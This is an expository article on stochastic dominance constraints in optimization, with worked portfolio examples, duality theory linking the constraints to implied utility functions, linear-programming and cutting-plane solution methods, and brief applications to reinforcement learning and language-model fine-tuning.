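# Stochastic dominance constraints in optimization and reinforcement learning

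## What a stochastic dominance constraint requires

A stochastic dominance constraint limits the choices in an optimization problem with uncertain outcomes to those whose whole distribution of outcomes is at least as good as that of a chosen benchmark, such as the return on a stock index or the results of a system already in use. The optimizer then maximizes a separate objective, usually a mean, among those choices. Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński began publishing on such constraints in 2003. In *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2004), they derived the conditions that an optimal solution must meet and tried the method on a portfolio problem. Investment is still the standard application, but researchers have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and to fine-tuning language models.

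One reason to impose a stochastic dominance constraint is that an agent that maximizes only the mean ignores risk. If such an agent can choose between 4 units of some good for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding 6,000 units and a 999 in 1,000 chance of yielding nothing, it takes the gamble, because the gamble's mean is 6. It would be indifferent between the gamble and 6 units for certain, since both have the same mean. Ignoring risk would do little harm over a very long run of independent repetitions, because the average outcome would settle near 6 units. It matters much more when the agent chooses only once.

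In their 2024 textbook, *Risk-Averse Optimization and Control*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński give less artificial examples of what happens when a decision-maker looks only at the mean. An investor puts everything into the one or few assets with the best prospects, and an oil company spends its whole exploration budget on one project. A public-health authority may neglect a particular group of patients, or promote measures with a significant probability of very bad effects.

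The classical fix is to maximize the mean of a utility function $u$, which assigns a value to each outcome and can give large gains less weight. But this requires choosing $u$, and Ruszczyński notes in the lecture slides *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization* (2014) that utility functions are hard to elicit in practice. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by ranking one random outcome above another only when every utility function in a whole class gives the same ranking.

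### First- and second-order dominance

Let $X$ be the random outcome of some option, with larger values better. Its distribution function, $F_X(\eta) = P(X \le \eta)$, is the probability that $X$ comes out at or below the threshold $\eta$. The quantile $Q_X(p)$ reads the same curve in the other direction: it is the smallest value $\eta$ for which $F_X(\eta)$ reaches $p$, so that $Q_X(0.5)$ is the median. The expected shortfall below $\eta$ is

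$$E[(\eta - X)_+], \qquad \text{where } (z)_+ = \max(z, 0).$$

This is the average amount by which $X$ falls below the threshold, counting zero when it does not. (Finance texts often use the same words for the average of the worst outcomes, a different quantity that also goes by the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR.)

$X$ first-order stochastically dominates $Y$ (FSD) if $F_X(\eta) \le F_Y(\eta)$ for every $\eta$, meaning that $X$ is at most as likely as $Y$ to fall at or below any given threshold. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) starts from an equivalent condition, that every quantile of $X$ is at least the matching quantile of $Y$. FSD also holds exactly when $E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)]$ for every nondecreasing utility function $u$, so anyone who never prefers less to more weakly prefers $X$ to $Y$.

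$X$ dominates $Y$ in the second order (SSD) if $E[(\eta - X)_+] \le E[(\eta - Y)_+]$ for every $\eta$. This holds exactly when $E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)]$ for every nondecreasing, concave utility function $u$. Concavity means that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before, which is how expected utility theory represents risk aversion.

The two conditions are closely related, because the expected shortfall below $\eta$ is the area under the distribution function up to $\eta$. For a single outcome $x$, the amount $(\eta - x)_+$ is the length of the stretch of thresholds running from $x$ up to $\eta$. Averaging that length over the possible outcomes gives

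$$E[(\eta - X)_+] = \int_{-\infty}^{\eta} F_X(t)\,dt.$$

If the curve $F_X$ never rises above $F_Y$, the area under $F_X$ up to any point is no larger than the area under $F_Y$. FSD therefore implies SSD, but the converse is false.

### 4 for certain against 0 or 6

Let $X$ pay 4 for certain, and let $Y$ pay 0 or 6 with equal chance.

| Threshold $\eta$ | Expected shortfall of $X$ | Expected shortfall of $Y$ | $P(X \le \eta)$ | $P(Y \le \eta)$ |
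|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

SSD requires the shortfall of $X$ to be no larger than that of $Y$ at every threshold, including those between the rows. Below 0 neither option has a shortfall. From 0 to 4 only $Y$ has one, and it grows to 2. Between 4 and 6 the shortfall of $X$ grows twice as fast as that of $Y$, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. Above 6 both grow at the same rate and the gap stays at 1. So $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second order, and every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer weakly prefers the certain 4 to $Y$.

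$X$ does not dominate $Y$ in the first order, because $X$ always falls below 5 while $Y$ does so only half the time. Someone who needs 5 units to pay off a debt, and for whom anything less is useless, does better with $Y$. That person's utility function is nondecreasing, which is all that first-order dominance requires, but it is not concave. $Y$ does not dominate $X$ in the first order either, since $Y$ falls below 3 half the time and $X$ never does.

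The constant gap of 1 at high thresholds is the difference between the two means, 4 and 3. Once a threshold lies above every possible outcome, the expected shortfall is simply $\eta$ minus the mean, and the option with the smaller shortfall must have the higher mean. In general, then, SSD implies a mean at least as high. (The utility characterization gives the same result at once, because $u(x) = x$ is nondecreasing and concave.)

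For $X$ to dominate $Y$, the lowest possible value of $X$ must also be at least as high as that of $Y$. Otherwise, some threshold gives $X$ a positive shortfall and $Y$ none, and dominance fails. So when one option has a higher mean but a worse worst case than another, neither dominates. For example, 2 for certain has a lower mean than the same 0 or 6 but a better worst case, so neither dominates. The same is true of 4 for certain and the 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000, the gamble that made maximizing the mean look reckless.

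Often, neither of two distributions dominates the other. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025), call dominance a tight requirement in practice because outcomes that meet it are often hard to find. Orders above the second are progressively easier to satisfy.

Dominance also compares only the distributions of outcomes, so an option that dominates a benchmark can still do worse than it on a particular day. In *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering* (2004), Dentcheva and Ruszczyński use an example that amounts to a fair coin toss paying −1 on heads and 1 on tails. Swapping the two payoffs gives a second bet with the same distribution. Each bet therefore dominates the other, although one of them pays 2 more on any given toss.

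### The constrained problem

With these definitions the general problem takes one line:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x) \succeq Y.$$

Here $x$ is a decision from the set $\mathcal{X}$ of available decisions, $f(x)$ is the objective, $G(x)$ is the random outcome of the decision, $Y$ is the benchmark, and $\succeq$ denotes stochastic dominance of the chosen order. In a portfolio problem, $x$ lists the fraction of capital in each asset, $G(x)$ is the portfolio's return, $f(x)$ is usually the mean of $G(x)$, and $Y$ might be the return of an index. The decisions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set.

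Suppose the benchmark is again 0 or 6 with equal chance, the constraint is SSD, and the objective is the mean. Four options are on offer:

- 2 for certain fails, because its mean is below 3.
- 4 for certain passes, with a mean of 4.
- 1 or 9 with equal chance passes, even in the first order, with a mean of 5.
- The 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000 fails. Its expected shortfall below 6 is 5.994, against 3 for the benchmark.

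The solution is the option that yields 1 or 9, even though it is riskier than the certain 4. The constraint only removes options that fail to dominate the benchmark, and the solution is the remaining option with the highest mean.

The benchmark settles the case of the long shot, which dominance alone could not, by making one option the default that the others have to dominate. The result depends heavily on which option is the default. If the 1-in-1,000 gamble were the benchmark, 4 for certain would fail because its mean is too low, and the agent would have to keep gambling. Ruszczyński's slides suggest taking the benchmark from an existing decision $\bar{x}$, so that $Y = G(\bar{x})$. The feasible set is then never empty, because every outcome dominates itself.

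More familiar ways of controlling risk use one or two numbers in place of a benchmark. A variance penalty maximizes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, and it can reject a better option. With $\lambda = 1$, an even chance of 1 or 9 scores $5 - 16 = -11$, while a certain 1 scores 1, so the optimizer chooses the certain 1 even though the gamble never pays less. Ruszczyński therefore lists the mean–variance model as inconsistent with dominance. A chance constraint caps the probability of falling below a threshold but ignores how far below the outcome falls. If the cap allows a probability of one half of ending below 1, an even chance of 0 or 6 passes, and so does an even chance of −1,000 or 6. A single CVaR limit accounts for the size of losses, but only as an average over one share of the outcomes. If the worst half must average at least 0, four equally likely payoffs of −100, 100,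 100 and 100 satisfy the limit, even though the worst quarter averages −100. SSD amounts to a CVaR limit at every share, with the benchmark setting each limit. The user therefore has to justify the benchmark instead of a particular $\lambda$ or threshold. The solution also implies a utility function, which the user doesn't have to specify.

### Policies, returns and long shots

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's interaction with its environment as a Markov decision process. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent repeatedly selects an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present situation and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The return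 is the total reward over an episode. Later rewards are often discounted, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is random and the policy often is too, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Standard training maximizes its mean. The constrained problem needs little change to fit this setting. The decision $x$ becomes a policy, $G(x)$ becomes its return, and a natural benchmark is the return of a policy already in use, called the reference policy. Simpler constraints can also be applied to policies. For instance, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) maximizes the expected return under limits on the probability of a violation.

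For language models, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) modifies a method that fine-tunes a model on human feedback while limiting its expected cost, where cost is a score for harmful output. The new version compares the whole cost distribution with that of a reference model and trains toward first-order dominance, with lower costs counting as better. It adds a term to the training objective, which is weaker than a constraint because a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh a violation. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also penalizes violations, on the grounds that first-order dominance between returns is typically hard to enforce directly during learning.

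The gamble on 6,000 is a mild case of what philosophers call fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a vast enough gain to any certain modest good. Wilkinson defines it precisely in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020): for any probability $\varepsilon > 0$ and any finite value $v$, there is a finite $V$ such that getting $V$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting $v$ for certain. An agent that maximizes the mean is fanatical whenever payoffs have no upper limit, because any $V$ above $v/\varepsilon$ is large enough. Wilkinson's example is a donor with 2,000 dollars who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Expected value theory favours the physics, even if the chance of success is 1 in $10^{100}$.

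Wilkinson thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it, while Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), defends a position in between. Whoever is right, the designer of a trained agent also has to worry that an enormous gain at tiny odds may just be an error in the agent's estimates, because the agent has seen very rare events seldom or never.

A dominance constraint can exclude such gambles. With 4 for certain as the benchmark, the expected shortfall below 4 must be zero, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize fails however large the prize is. An option that pays 3 once in a million times and 100 otherwise also fails, and an agent that rejects such an option will hardly ever depart from its default. Against the benchmark of 0 or 6, the second option passes easily and the long shot still fails. The practical question is whether available benchmarks,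 such as the returns of a reference policy, would also make a trained agent refuse long shots while still letting it depart from its default in ordinary cases.

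## Second-order constraints and the utility functions they imply

The utility function that a second-order constraint implies is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved to be concave and nondecreasing. If a factory may burn at most 100 tonnes of coal and the multiplier on that cap is 7, one more tonne would add about 7 to its profit. If a charge of 7 per tonne replaced the cap, the factory could do no better than to burn the same 100 tonnes. For a dominance constraint, the multiplier is a function instead of a number.

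### A constraint for every threshold

Second-order dominance requires one inequality between expected shortfalls for each threshold $\eta$, so even a problem with a single decision variable has infinitely many constraints. The theory assumes that $\mathcal{X}$ is convex, $f$ is concave, and $G(x)$ is concave in $x$ for every random outcome. A portfolio's return satisfies the last assumption because it is linear in the shares. Under these assumptions, the expected shortfall of $G(x)$ is convex in $x$, so each inequality admits a convex set of decisions. The feasible set is the intersection of these sets, so it is also convex. First-order constraints generally don't produce a convex feasible set.

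In a small portfolio problem that illustrates the constraint, cash pays 1 and a risky asset pays 0 or 3 with equal chance. An investor who puts a share $x \in [0, 1]$ of the capital into the risky asset receives $1 - x$ or $1 + 2x$, with mean $1 + 0.5x$. The benchmark pays 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The mean rises with $x$, so the best share is the largest one that the constraint allows.

For any threshold $\eta$ from 0.5 to 1.5, the benchmark's shortfall is $0.5(\eta - 0.5)$. A portfolio with a share $x > 0.5$ of its capital at risk has a larger shortfall, $0.5(\eta - 1 + x)$, at the same thresholds, so it violates the constraint. The two shortfalls are equal when $x = 0.5$. The best share is therefore 0.5, and the portfolio then pays 0.5 or 2, with a mean of 1.25 against 1 for the benchmark.

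### Why the thresholds need a bounded interval

Proofs that a multiplier exists usually rely on strict feasibility (the Slater condition), which requires some decision to satisfy every inequality with room to spare. A dominance constraint over all thresholds never meets this condition. As Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs*, the benchmark's shortfall is zero at any threshold at or below its lowest value, and no outcome can have a shortfall less than zero. If the benchmark has no lowest value, both shortfalls still shrink to zero as the threshold falls, so the gap between them does too. Haskell encounters the same obstacle with multidimensional outcomes in *Aspects of optimization with increasing concave stochastic order constraints*.

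Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's remedy is to impose the inequalities only for thresholds in an interval $[a, b]$. They then require uniform dominance, which means that some decision $\bar{x}$ in $\mathcal{X}$ satisfies

$$\min_{\eta \in [a,b]} \Big( E[(\eta - Y)_+] - E[(\eta - G(\bar{x}))_+] \Big) > 0.$$

The interval must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. The difference in brackets is a continuous function of $\eta$, so it attains its minimum on a compact interval. If there is some room at each threshold, there is therefore a fixed positive amount of room at all of them. On the whole line, the room could shrink toward zero without reaching it.

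If the benchmark is the outcome of an existing decision, that decision has the same shortfalls as the benchmark, so it satisfies the constraint only with equality. Uniform dominance therefore requires another decision with a strictly smaller shortfall at every threshold in the interval.

In the portfolio problem, $a$ has to lie above 0.5. With the interval $[0.6, 1.5]$, a risky share of 0.25 meets the condition. It pays 0.75 or 1.5, and its shortfall is smaller than the benchmark's by at least 0.05 at every threshold in the interval. Dropping the thresholds below 0.6 leaves the best share unchanged at 0.5.

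With other assets, restricting the constraint to $[0.6, 1.5]$ could allow much larger losses. For example, an outcome of −4.4 with probability 0.01 and 2 otherwise has an expected shortfall below 0.6 of 0.05, the same as the benchmark's, and it also passes at every higher threshold. The restricted constraint therefore admits this outcome, while the full constraint excludes it because the benchmark never pays less than 0.5. An interval that covers the benchmark's whole range would restore the full constraint, but strict feasibility would fail again. A user who relies on strict feasibility for the guarantee must therefore give up some protection in the worst cases.

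### From prices on thresholds to a utility function

If there were only finitely many thresholds $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$, the standard construction would give each one a price $\mu_i \ge 0$ and add the priced slack to the objective:

$$f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^m \mu_i \Big( E[(\eta_i - Y)_+] - E[(\eta_i - G(x))_+] \Big).$$

With a whole interval of thresholds, the prices become a nonnegative measure $\mu$, which can place lumps of weight on single thresholds or spread it over a range. Compactness matters here for a second time. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear way of pricing continuous functions on $[a, b]$ is an integral against a measure. On the whole line, some linear prices put their weight "at infinity" and match no measure on thresholds. The Lagrangian is

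$$\Lambda(x, \mu) = f(x) + \int_a^b \Big( E[(\eta - Y)_+] - E[(\eta - G(x))_+] \Big)\, \mu(d\eta).$$

Now take any random outcome $X$ with a finite mean and exchange the integral over thresholds with the expectation over outcomes:

$$\int_a^b E[(\eta - X)_+]\, \mu(d\eta) = E\left[ \int_a^b (\eta - X)_+ \, \mu(d\eta) \right] = -E[u(X)],$$

$$\text{where} \qquad u(t) = -\int_a^b (\eta - t)_+ \, \mu(d\eta).$$

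Applying this to both $Y$ and $G(x)$ turns the Lagrangian into

$$L(x, u) = f(x) + E[u(G(x))] - E[u(Y)].$$

The thresholds have disappeared, and the mean of a utility function has taken their place. Each threshold contributes a penalty $-(\eta - t)_+$, which rises with slope 1 up to $\eta$ and stays at zero from there on. Such a function is nondecreasing and concave, and so is any sum or integral of them with nonnegative weights. The exact shape follows from the definition:

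| Outcome $t$ | Implied $u(t)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| $t \ge b$ | 0 | 0 above $b$ |
| $a \le t < b$ | concave and nondecreasing | total weight on thresholds above $t$ |
| $t < a$ | a straight line | total weight on $[a, b]$ |

(Where a lump of weight sits exactly at $t$, the slope changes abruptly. The table gives the slope to the right of $t$.)

The function is therefore flat above $b$ and linear below $a$. In between, its slope falls as $t$ rises, and it falls fastest where the Lagrange multipliers are concentrated. Dentcheva and Römisch use the same construction for higher orders in *Stability and Sensitivity of Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization Models*. Third-order dominance compares mean squared shortfalls instead of mean shortfalls, and the resulting $u$ has no kinks. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected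 utility theory* (2004) that a dominance constraint written in terms of quantiles leads instead to utilities that weight outcomes by their rank.

Conversely, any concave, nondecreasing function that is zero above $b$ and linear below $a$ determines the measure $\mu$ through the drops in its slope. Choosing how $\mu$ weights the thresholds is therefore the same as choosing a utility function from this class, which we call $\mathcal{U}$.

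### The duality theorem

Suppose that the convexity assumptions and uniform dominance hold, and that a decision $\hat{x}$ satisfies the dominance constraint on $[a, b]$. Then $\hat{x}$ solves the constrained problem if and only if some function $\hat{u}$ in $\mathcal{U}$ meets two conditions:

$$\hat{x} \text{ maximizes } f(x) + E[\hat{u}(G(x))] \text{ over all } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

$$E[\hat{u}(G(\hat{x}))] = E[\hat{u}(Y)].$$

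The benchmark does not appear in the first condition, so $\hat{x}$ is also optimal if we add $\hat{u}$ to the objective and drop the dominance constraint. Under the second condition, multipliers can be positive only at thresholds where the shortfalls of $G(\hat{x})$ and $Y$ are equal. When $f$ is the mean of $G(x)$, the first condition means that $\hat{x}$ maximizes $E[v(G(x))]$ for the utility function $v(t) = t + \hat{u}(t)$.

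One direction of the proof is short. Let $x$ be any feasible decision. Dominance gives $E[\hat{u}(G(x))] \ge E[\hat{u}(Y)]$, so

$$f(x) \le f(x) + E[\hat{u}(G(x))] - E[\hat{u}(Y)] \le f(\hat{x}) + E[\hat{u}(G(\hat{x}))] - E[\hat{u}(Y)] = f(\hat{x}).$$

The middle step uses the first condition, and the last step uses the second. The argument requires neither convexity nor strict feasibility. A utility function that meets both conditions therefore proves that a feasible solution is optimal, however the function was found.

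The harder direction is showing that such a function exists. Imagine a game in which one player picks $x$ to make $L(x, u)$ large and an opponent then picks $u$ from $\mathcal{U}$ to make it small. If $G(x)$ fails to dominate $Y$ on $[a, b]$, the opponent can find a $u$ that ranks it below $Y$ and scale that $u$ up without limit, which drives $L$ to minus infinity. If $G(x)$ does dominate, the opponent can do no better than $u = 0$, and the first player receives $f(x)$. Playing this game well is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. The dual problem reverses the order of play:

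$$\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \Big\{ f(x) + E[u(G(x))] - E[u(Y)] \Big\}.$$

Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the value of the dual is at least that of the original problem. By the theorem, the two values are equal and some $\hat{u}$ attains the minimum.

Without strict feasibility this can fail. Suppose the benchmark is 1 with certainty, a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 yields $1 - x^2$ with certainty, and the objective is $x$. Only $x = 0$ is feasible. Any function in $\mathcal{U}$ has some finite slope $m$ just below 1, so moving from 0 to a small $x$ lowers utility by at most about $mx^2$ and raises the objective by $x$. For small enough $x$ the gain is larger than the loss, so $x = 0$ could be optimal only if the slope were infinite, which no function in $\mathcal{U}$ allows.

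Uniform dominance rules this out by bounding the price. If the decision $\bar{x}$ has at least $\delta$ of room at every threshold, then $L(\bar{x}, \hat{u})$ is at least $f(\bar{x}) + \delta\mu([a,b])$, and it cannot exceed the optimal value $f(\hat{x})$. Hence

$$\mu([a,b]) \le \frac{f(\hat{x}) - f(\bar{x})}{\delta}.$$

In the portfolio problem with thresholds in $[0.6, 1.5]$, a share of 0.25 gives a mean of 1.125 and leaves a slack of 0.05 in the dominance constraint, so the total Lagrange multiplier is at most $(1.25 - 1.125)/0.05 = 2.5$.

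*Optimality and duality theory for stochastic optimization problems with nonlinear dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) develops a second version of the theory. It introduces an extra random variable $X$ and splits the constraint in two, requiring $G(x)$ to be at least $X$ in every scenario and $X$ to dominate $Y$. The first constraint has a Lagrange multiplier for each scenario. At the optimum, this multiplier is a slope of $\hat{u}$ at that scenario's outcome, which is the marginal utility of one more unit there. Once these multipliers are fixed, $x$ and $X$ can be optimized separately, which decomposition algorithms exploit. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2025) derives optimality conditions for decisions that can depend on partial information, with a view to dynamic problems.

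### Many utility functions for one portfolio

In the portfolio problem, a price of 1 on the threshold 0.5 and nothing elsewhere gives

$$u(t) = -(0.5 - t)_+ = \min(t - 0.5,\, 0).$$

Both conditions of the theorem hold. The portfolio with $x = 0.5$ never pays less than 0.5, and neither does the benchmark, so both have an expected utility of 0. The function to maximize is

$$1 + 0.5x + E[u(G(x))] = 1 + 0.5x - 0.5(x - 0.5)_+,$$

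which climbs from 1 at $x = 0$ to 1.25 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays level. The combined utility $v(t) = t + u(t)$ has slope 2 below 0.5 and slope 1 above it, so a unit lost below 0.5 counts double.

Because the function is flat from 0.5 to 1, every share in that range is a maximizer. An investor who maximized $v$ without the benchmark constraint might therefore put everything into the risky asset. The theorem guarantees only that the constrained solution is among the maximizers, so the constraint is still needed to choose between them. Any multiplier above 1 on the same threshold would make 0.5 the only maximizer.

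Multipliers on other thresholds also work. A multiplier of 1 on the threshold 1 gives $u(t) = \min(t - 1, 0)$, which scores every share from 0 to 1 the same. These functions all support the same solution but rank the alternatives differently. The first ranks the half-risky portfolio above pure cash, and the last ranks them equally. The investor's attitude to risk therefore can't be inferred from a single multiplier.

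The disagreement also affects the multiplier's prediction when the benchmark changes. If the benchmark's worse payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the best share rises to 0.6 and the mean to 1.3. The multiplier of 1 on the threshold 0.5 correctly predicts this gain of 0.05 in the mean, because the benchmark's expected utility falls by half of 0.1. If the worse payoff rises to 0.6 instead, the best share falls to 0.4 and the mean to 1.2. The same $u$ now predicts no change, since it is flat above 0.5, while the multiplier on the threshold 1 predicts the fall correctly. Dentcheva and Römisch prove a general result of this kind for small changes in the probability distributions, assuming uniform dominance, a compact set of decisions and a unique solution. They call the function that gives the correct rate of change a shadow utility function. The multiplier that plays this role can depend on the direction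 of the change.

The strict-feasibility argument required $a$ to be above 0.5, so it does not cover multipliers that put weight on 0.5. Linear programming does. When the benchmark has finitely many values, only the shortfalls at those values need checking, here 0.5 and 1.5. This is because the benchmark's shortfall is a straight line between neighbouring values, and a convex function that lies on or below a line at both ends also does so in between. With finitely many scenarios and linear payoffs, each shortfall $(\eta - G(x))_+$ can be replaced by an extra variable that must be at least $\eta - G(x)$ and at least zero. If linear inequalities also define the available decisions, the problem is a linear program. Duality for linear programs requires only that an optimal solution exist, not strict feasibility, so it holds even though the multiplier at 0.5 can be arbitrarily large.

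Sun and colleagues derive a utility function without requiring linear payoffs. For each benchmark value $\eta$, they replace the portfolio's expected shortfall by the largest sum of $p_i(\eta - G_i(x))$ over nonempty sets of scenarios, where $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $G_i(x)$ is the outcome in it. This sum equals the expected shortfall when the shortfall is positive, but can be negative when the shortfall is zero. At the threshold 0.5, for example, a portfolio with a risky share of 0.25 scores −0.125 instead of 0, so strict feasibility holds even though the threshold is the benchmark's lowest value. Since the new quantity never exceeds the expected shortfall, Lagrange multipliers that support the solution under the new formula also support it under the old one, and they again yield a utility function. The condition is that some available decision dominates the benchmark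 in the first order and has outcomes that always exceed the benchmark's lowest value. The example with $1 - x^2$ necessarily fails this condition.

### Is an implied utility function a preference?

The implied utility function changes with the available assets, whereas a utility function in economics is supposed to describe a person, whose attitude to risk should not change because a new asset comes on the market. Suppose the benchmark is still 0.5 or 1.5, and the risky asset pays 0 or $R$ with equal chance, for some $R$ above 2. The best share is 0.5 for every such $R$, because the constraint binds on the bad payoff, $1 - x$. The mean rises by $R/2 - 1$ for each unit of $x$, and offsetting this takes a total multiplier of at least $R - 2$. At $R = 3$ a multiplier of 1 is enough. At $R = 4$ an investor with that multiplier would put everything into the risky asset and end up with nothing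 half the time. No single function in $\mathcal{U}$ therefore supports the share of 0.5 for every $R$.

The implied utility function $u$ is flat above $b$, so the combined utility $v(t) = t + u(t)$ rises without limit at slope 1. Maximizing the mean of a fixed $v$ would therefore be fanatical in the sense defined earlier. Under the constraint, $v$ is not fixed. The penalty for falling below the benchmark grows with the prize, so no prize is large enough to justify violating the constraint. Reusing the implied utility function from one problem in another loses this protection, because the penalty no longer adjusts to the prize.

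It is therefore better to interpret $u$ as a shadow price than as the decision maker's preferences, since it depends on the available alternatives. The benchmark stays fixed across problems, as does the requirement that no risk-averse person prefer it to the solution. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2022) interprets the dual similarly, as robust optimization over all the utility functions in the class. The solution must be at least as good as the benchmark even under the least favorable of these functions.

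This reply has a price of its own, because the rule that stays fixed is not expected utility maximization under any function. Compare two options:

- $A$ pays 0.5 or 2 with equal chance. It dominates the benchmark and has a mean of 1.25.
- $B$ pays 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 1.45, but its expected shortfall below 1 is 0.45, against 0.25 for the benchmark, so it fails.

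The rule selects $A$. Now suppose each option is received with probability one half, and a payoff of 2 is received otherwise. Both mixtures dominate the benchmark, and the one containing $B$ has the higher mean, 1.725 against 1.625, so the rule selects $B$'s mixture. An expected-utility maximizer who preferred $A$ to $B$ would also prefer the mixture containing $A$, since the other half is the same in both. Anyone who thinks rationality requires this consistency has a real objection to dominance constraints, and pointing out that $u$ is only a Lagrange multiplier does not answer it.

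The implied utility function is still useful for checking a benchmark. If $R$ is 1,002, the total shadow price is at least 1,000, and a unit lost below 0.5 counts at least 1,001 times as much as a unit gained above 1.5. A user who finds that ratio absurd can lower the benchmark's worst payoff, or add a slightly lower payoff with a small probability, and solve the problem again.

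## Computing solutions: why first-order constraints are harder than second-order ones

Changing the benchmark and solving again is practical only if each solve is fast, which is often true with a second-order constraint. When outcomes are linear in the decision, the problem is a linear program, and standard software can solve linear programs with millions of variables. A first-order constraint on the same data requires variables that can only be 0 or 1, and in the worst case the solution time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

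### A linear program for second-order dominance

Suppose there are $N$ scenarios, where scenario $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the decision $x$ yields $G_i(x)$. The benchmark $Y$ takes the values $y_1 < \dots < y_M$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_M$. Its expected shortfall below $y_j$, written $v_j = E[(y_j - Y)_+]$, does not depend on $x$, so the user can calculate it in advance.

We only need to check the constraint at the thresholds $y_1, \dots, y_M$. The previous section showed why thresholds between two neighbouring benchmark values add no further restriction. Below $y_1$ the benchmark has no expected shortfall, and if $G(x)$ has none at $y_1$, it has none at any lower threshold. Above $y_M$ the benchmark's expected shortfall grows by 1 for each unit the threshold rises. No expected shortfall can grow faster, so if $G(x)$ satisfies the constraint at $y_M$, it satisfies it at every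 higher threshold.

The $M$ remaining inequalities still contain the kinked function $(\cdot)_+$. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński removed it with the extra variables mentioned in the previous section, one variable $s_{ij}$ for each pair of scenario and threshold:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X},\, s} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{ij} \ge y_j - G_i(x), \quad s_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^N p_i s_{ij} \le v_j.$$

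The solver may set $s_{ij}$ higher than the true shortfall, but that only makes the last inequality harder to meet. The program's feasible decisions are therefore exactly those that satisfy the dominance constraint.

This adds $NM$ variables and $NM + M$ inequalities, not counting the nonnegativity constraints on $s_{ij}$. With 1,000 scenarios and 1,000 benchmark values, that is a million variables and 1,001,000 inequalities. If the benchmark is an index observed on the same days as the assets, $M = N$, and doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the program's size.

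Luedtke (2007), in *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, found a way to write the constraint with far fewer inequalities. The variables $\pi_{ij}$ in his program are probabilities. Imagine that in scenario $i$ someone exchanges the outcome $G_i(x)$ for a lottery that pays the benchmark value $y_j$ with probability $\pi_{ij}$. In the version that Dai and colleagues give, the program requires

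$$\sum_j \pi_{ij} = 1, \qquad \sum_j y_j \pi_{ij} \le G_i(x), \qquad \sum_i p_i \pi_{ij} = q_j.$$

Each lottery has a mean no higher than the outcome it replaces, and together the lotteries reproduce the benchmark's distribution. A risk-averse person would gain nothing from any of these exchanges, and so weakly prefers $G(x)$ to $Y$. Conversely, such lotteries exist whenever $G(x)$ dominates $Y$, which follows from a theorem Volker Strassen published in 1965. If $G(x)$ is 4 for certain and $Y$ is 0 or 6 with equal chance, the lottery is $Y$ itself, whose mean of 3 is below 4. The program still has $NM$ variables but only $2N + M$ constraints, which is 3,000 in the earlier example instead of 1,001,000.

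### Adding inequalities only where a trial solution fails

Cutting-plane methods do without the extra variables altogether. For any set $J$ of scenarios,

$$\sum_{i \in J} p_i \big(y_j - G_i(x)\big) \le E[(y_j - G(x))_+],$$

and the two sides are equal when $J$ contains exactly the scenarios in which the outcome falls below $y_j$. Adding a scenario above the threshold would lower the sum, and so would leaving out one below it. The shortfall constraint at $y_j$ therefore amounts to requiring that the left side be at most $v_j$ for every $J$. That is $2^N$ inequalities for each threshold, all of them linear if $G_i$ is. Nobody could write them all down, but a solver needs only a few:

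1. Maximize $f(x)$ over the available decisions, ignoring dominance.
2. Calculate the expected shortfall of the resulting decision at every benchmark value. If none exceeds $v_j$, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a threshold $y_j$ where the shortfall is too large, let $J$ be the scenarios in which the outcome falls below it, and add the inequality for that $J$ and $y_j$.
4. Maximize again subject to all the inequalities added so far, and return to step 2.

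The final decision is optimal because every round allowed every decision that satisfies the full constraint, and perhaps some others. With linear outcomes, the procedure must end because each new inequality excludes the decision that led to it and there are finitely many inequalities to add.

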